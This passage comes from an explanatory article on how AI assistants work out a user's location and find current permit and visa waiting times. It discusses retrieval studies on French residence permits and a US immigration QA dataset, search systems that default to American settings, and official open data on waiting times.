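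Even setting the country to "Unknown" had an effect. When the researchers did this in both the profile and the system prompt, Llama's rate was 2.9%. Some answers treated "Unknown" as a real place with locals and a kingdom. A developer who doesn't know the user's location may do better to leave the field out.

The study doesn't show what happens when the stored location and the question disagree. If the user in Berlin writes "my house in Portugal", the models may well use Portugal. The risk is probably greater with a question like "How long will the permit for my house take?", because the stored location is then the only one available to the model.

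### What a search has to get right

An assistant that knows the jurisdiction still needs the current figure. Its search has to find a recent enough page from the right office and the figure for the right type of application. The assistant also has to recognise whether that figure is a legal limit, a target or an observed time.

Small failure rates add up over these steps. Suppose a search finds the right office in 90% of cases, the right type of application in 90% of those, and a current figure in 80% of what remains. The answer is then right in about 65% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). These percentages are invented, and no study discussed here has measured them for permit or visa times.

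If the assistant assumes the wrong place, a web search can return accurate information that doesn't apply to the user. For example, if it adds "Berlin" to its search terms for a question about Portugal, it may find an official, up-to-date page from a Berlin building authority and cite it correctly. The citation makes the answer look reliable, although the page doesn't cover Portugal.

### Retrieval and French residence permits

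*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) reports the closest test of retrieval for immigration questions. The researchers wrote a program that generated profiles of foreign workers in France. Six annotators with varying knowledge of the procedures and one specialist in international recruitment determined the right residence permit for 52 of the profiles. Two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model then recommended permits, first using only their training and then with passages from French legal and administrative sources.

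| Part of the recommendation | Larger model alone | With retrieval | Smaller model alone | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit type | 50.0% | 75.0% | 30.8% | 57.7% |
| New permit or renewal | 88.5% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Whether a visa is needed | 53.8% | 55.8% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Every part correct | 25.0% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 25.0% |

Retrieval helped most with the permit type, and much of that improvement came from identifying which legal regime applies. Algerians, for example, come under a separate agreement between France and Algeria rather than the general immigration code. Getting the regime wrong, like getting the deciding office wrong, makes the later details useless.

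The larger model got worse at telling a renewal from a new application, but the drop from 88.5% to 82.7% is only three profiles out of 52. Retrieval hardly changed the answers about visas, possibly because the prompt didn't stress that part. Even the larger model with retrieval got every part right in only about a third of cases.

The benefit of retrieval may be smaller than the table suggests. To save work, the annotators confirmed or corrected draft answers that the larger Qwen model had produced with retrieval, so any mistake they overlooked would favour the same kind of system. Abtout and colleagues acknowledge that the shared model family may have introduced a bias.

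The models in this test also had an easier task than an assistant searching the web. The researchers had already collected the French sources, so retrieval couldn't return a Belgian page or a ten-year-old forum post. None of the answers involved a waiting time, which changes much more often than the list of permit types.

### How much immigration information goes out of date

*ImmigrationQA* (Shportun, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write questions and answers about US immigration from government pages and other sources. Of the 16,065 training pairs, 7,640 (47.6%) are labeled time-sensitive, meaning their answers may become wrong if the rules change.

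A program set this label whenever an answer contained a year, a fee, a form number or a legal citation, so the 47.6% is a rough estimate. An answer giving the official end of the Vietnam hostilities as 15 October 1978 would get the label, although that date is unlikely to change. An answer such as "usually about six months" wouldn't get it, even though processing times are among the first facts to go out of date. The collection may therefore contain outdated processing times that are unlabelled.

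Training a model on such material doesn't keep it current. Shportun trained a small Llama model on the collection, and it answered 16.8% of 101 test questions fully correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 24.8% without special training or retrieval, but it had an advantage because it also wrote the reference answers and judged the responses. Shportun expects retrieval to do better on time-sensitive questions but didn't test it.

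Web search can also return outdated figures. OpenAI warns of this in ChatGPT search and advises users to check when a source was published or updated. For US visa interviews, checking the date may not be enough. Chennai's average wait fell by 72% within a month in 2025, so a page from three weeks earlier would have looked recent but been badly wrong.

### Search and American defaults

Older assistants assumed a Western setting even when they had web search. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024), 21 people with advanced technical training tried You Chat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity, which search the web and summarise the results. Twelve noticed Western assumptions in the answers. For example, a question about whether a government should provide universal health care produced an answer about the US government.

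The sample was small and the systems date from August 2024, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Its result fits the later finding by Ceron and colleagues, who saw no overall drop in how often models defaulted to the United States when they could search. A search for "building permit how long" can return American pages, just as a model answering from memory can give an American answer.

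Participants in the 2024 study also clicked on few sources, averaging about one per answer, compared with nearly four in ordinary Google results. A user who doesn't open the source may never notice that it comes from another city's building department. Some participants wanted the systems to ask for context before answering.

### Official times that a program can read

Assistants could skip part of the search if offices published their waiting times in a form programs can read. In the US, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and Chicago come close by publishing permit records as open data, including application and issue dates. An assistant could use these records to calculate the median wait for recent home extensions and say exactly which permits it had counted.

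If an assistant used only permits already issued, its calculation would leave out the slowest open cases, as happened with San Francisco's 114-day median. The assistant would also have to separate window replacements from new apartment blocks. A city could prevent these errors by publishing a current figure for each type of permit alongside the raw records.

England's planning statistics are available as spreadsheets. An assistant can use them to warn a homeowner that a district often misses the 8-week limit, but not to estimate a typical wait.

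Visa figures are mostly designed for people to read. The US State Department lists interview waits in a table on a web page. Canada's immigration department and USCIS have online tools where users select their application type. An assistant may be able to read the table or operate these tools, but a new page layout can break a program that depends on the old one.

Many places have no official figure for the actual wait. The EU has no common table of appointment waits at Schengen consulates, and many building departments publish only a legal limit or a target. An assistant that finds nothing better should give that limit and say that the actual wait is unknown. Otherwise, it may use a search result from a forum or a different office.

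### What each source can supply

| Source | The place | The current figure | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old conversations | Sometimes | No | Retrieval misses the clue |
| Saved note | Yes, if still true | No | The user has moved, or the house is elsewhere |
| IP address or device location | Only where the user seems to be | No | VPN, second home, visa from another country |
| Web search | Rarely without other clues | Yes, if the office publishes one | Wrong office or old page |
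| Open permit records | No | Yes, after a calculation | Open or very different cases distort the result |

A saved note and a web search can together supply both facts, but the assistant has to be sure the note applies to this application. It can check by asking the user to confirm a guess instead of asking an open question. For example, it might ask the user in Berlin, "Is this for the house in Portugal you mentioned?" The user can confirm a correct guess in one word, and correcting a wrong one takes little more effort than answering a question about the city.

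If memory and device location disagree, the assistant has good reason to ask which place the user means. When an old conversation mentions a house in Portugal and the IP address points to Berlin, the assistant shouldn't automatically use the newer or more precise location, because the city where someone is typing may have nothing to do with the permit. If both sources point to Berlin and the question mentions "my flat here", the assistant can search for Berlin's current figure without asking and name the city in its answer.
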